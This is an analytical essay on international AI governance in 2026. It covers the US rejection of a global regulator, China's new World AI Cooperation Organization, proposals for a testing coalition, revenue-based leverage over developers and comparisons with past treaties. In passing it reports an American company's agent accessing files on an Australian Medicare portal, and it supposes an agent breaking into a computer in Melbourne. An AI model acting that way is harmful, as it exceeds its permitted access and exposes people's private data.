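The United States rejects an international regulator in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that American legislators should make rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also said the US government was already testing new models with leading laboratories and coordinating fixes for software vulnerabilities.

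In India in February, he had also argued that concentrating on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries from taking a full part in the AI economy. He warned that measures in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control" (New India Abroad, *US totally rejects global AI governance*). He then told a session on American AI exports that a country gains "real AI sovereignty" by owning and using the best technology rather than by trying to build everything itself (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). This could be right even though the United States has an obvious commercial interest in persuading other countries of it.

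The objection about competition is strongest when rules apply to everyone. A $5 million test is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could ruin a company with ten employees. A computing limit like the one in the conditional treaty would exempt nearly all small companies, but governments would have to avoid gradually lowering it. The warning about control is also plausible, since Turkey used an international rule on terrorist financing to justify closer supervision of its associations.

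His argument about elected legislators works less well for harm that crosses borders. Australians cannot vote in American elections, but an American company's agent accessed files on their Medicare portal. If the US Congress passed no law on such incidents, Australia could regulate what OpenAI sells in Australia but could do much less about how OpenAI contains its agents in California.

Kratsios also wanted countries to make their own rules for understanding and using the technology, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. This resembles a national version of "build first, enforce later", because a government that does not understand AI will probably regulate it badly. But few governments have the resources to develop that understanding alone. Sharing test methods would help them while leaving them to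 make every decision about penalties.

American officials have shown some openness to this kind of cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on certain security threats, although the administration opposed developing AI frameworks through international bodies (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The United States has also agreed to an incident channel with China.

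The White House has chosen a voluntary approach at home. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The companies would build capacity first, but the accord provides for no legal penalties afterwards. Its value to other countries will depend on what the auditors publish, because a report that went only to OpenAI's board would not help a hospital in Melbourne decide whether to buy the company's model.

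Some company executives want the United States to lead a coalition instead. At the G7 summit in June, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed one that would set rules for AI, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. Amodei also wanted cooperation on chip trade that excluded China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. Washington could join such a group without accepting a global regulator. The group would also have leverage over China, but China would have no part in writing its rules.

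### The Chinese alternative

China, by contrast, supports international institutions and has created one. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the state news agency's report, does not mention tests of frontier models or penalties.

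The next day, President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. He wanted AI to remain under human control, but opposed stretching the idea of national security and placing one country's security above others' (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). At the Security Council a year earlier, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had supported a central role for the UN in AI governance and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

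These statements suggest that China would welcome a body that sets standards and trains officials but would resist one that restricts trade. It would probably see Trager's certificates as a new version of the American chip controls. The United States uses trade restrictions freely but does not want an international body to decide when they apply. A body that began with standards, testing and incident reports would avoid China's objection and some American ones.

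China has given up little so far by offering its support. It can veto any binding measure in the Security Council, and an organisation that offers training does not require it to reveal anything about its own models. Allowing a foreign evaluator to examine an unreleased Chinese model would be much better evidence of China's intentions.

Countries do not seem to think they must choose between the Chinese organisation and the other proposals. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised the new organisation in Shanghai and signed the September call two months later. Guterres attended the signing ceremony. But if several bodies developed separate tests, a developer could take its model to the most lenient one, unless governments agreed on whose results to accept.

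### What could work without the United States and China?

Chesterman and Hall's agency, Canada's board and the UN framework could all begin without either power. Members could report incidents in their own countries, compare test methods and share secure test sites. They could also examine many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the developers publish the weights. These tests would come too late to prevent a model's release, but they would help a ministry decide whether its hospitals should use the model.

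Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test most American models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to help independent experts when they signed the Paris Call, but the US government could still block access. The June 2026 directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, for example, would presumably have shut out a Kenyan evaluator. A coalition may therefore be able to work without the US government's participation, but it cannot do much testing of unreleased American models if that government objects.

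LaForge and Orr's market conditions could pressure developers in both countries. Suppose a developer earns 30 percent of its revenue in the coalition's markets, its new model will sell steadily for a year, and testing takes 30 days.

| What the developer does | Approximate loss of the model's revenue |
|---|---|
| Refuses the test and stays out of the coalition's markets | 30 percent |
| Delays the release everywhere until the test is over | 8 percent |
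| Releases at once elsewhere, and in the coalition after the test | 2.5 percent |

The developer would take the test but release the model elsewhere first, because that is the cheapest option. People in the coalition would get a tested product, but during that month they would have no protection from an agent running in California, which can break into a computer in Melbourne even if its developer sells nothing in Australia.

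The coalition could close this gap by applying the condition to the developer's conduct everywhere. A company that released an untested frontier model anywhere would lose access for that model throughout the coalition. This would remove the cheapest option and leave the developer to choose between losing 8 percent and losing 30 percent. The threat would work even if some governments gave way, as long as the rest accounted for more than about 8 percent of the developer's revenue. In practice they would need a larger share, because a model usually earns more before competitors catch up, so a delay costs more.

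The coalition would suffer too, since its businesses and hospitals might have to manage without the best model, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or restrictions on chips. The Netherlands, one of the first signatories of the September call, has some leverage because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But those machines contain American components, so a Dutch government that tried to use them against American developers would also risk retaliation.

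Trager's certification would be much less credible without the United States. If the United States failed to get a certificate, members would have to refuse goods and services that relied on American AI, which would now include a large share of what they buy from one another. The system could still put pressure on smaller countries, but it would then, like the FATF, be hardest on those with the least power. If the United States joined and China didn't, the trade controls would be workable, but Beijing would see them as the kind of protectionism it opposes.

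The conditional treaty would lose even more, because the institutes could pause development only in member countries. They might have authority over Mistral in France but almost none over its larger competitors. Leverage over access to foreign markets would not adequately replace that authority, since the treaty depends on stopping dangerous training before it finishes.

Governments can declare red lines without the great powers, but past treaties made without them have had very different results. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect without the United States, Russia or China. Its members destroyed tens of millions of their own mines, and legal trade in the weapon almost stopped. The nuclear ban treaty took effect in 2021 without any nuclear-armed members and has not eliminated any warheads. AI red lines would resemble the mine ban where the signatories have something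 to give up, such as their own use of autonomous weapons. A ban on building self-copying models would be closer to the nuclear treaty, because most developers able to build them would be in countries that had not signed.
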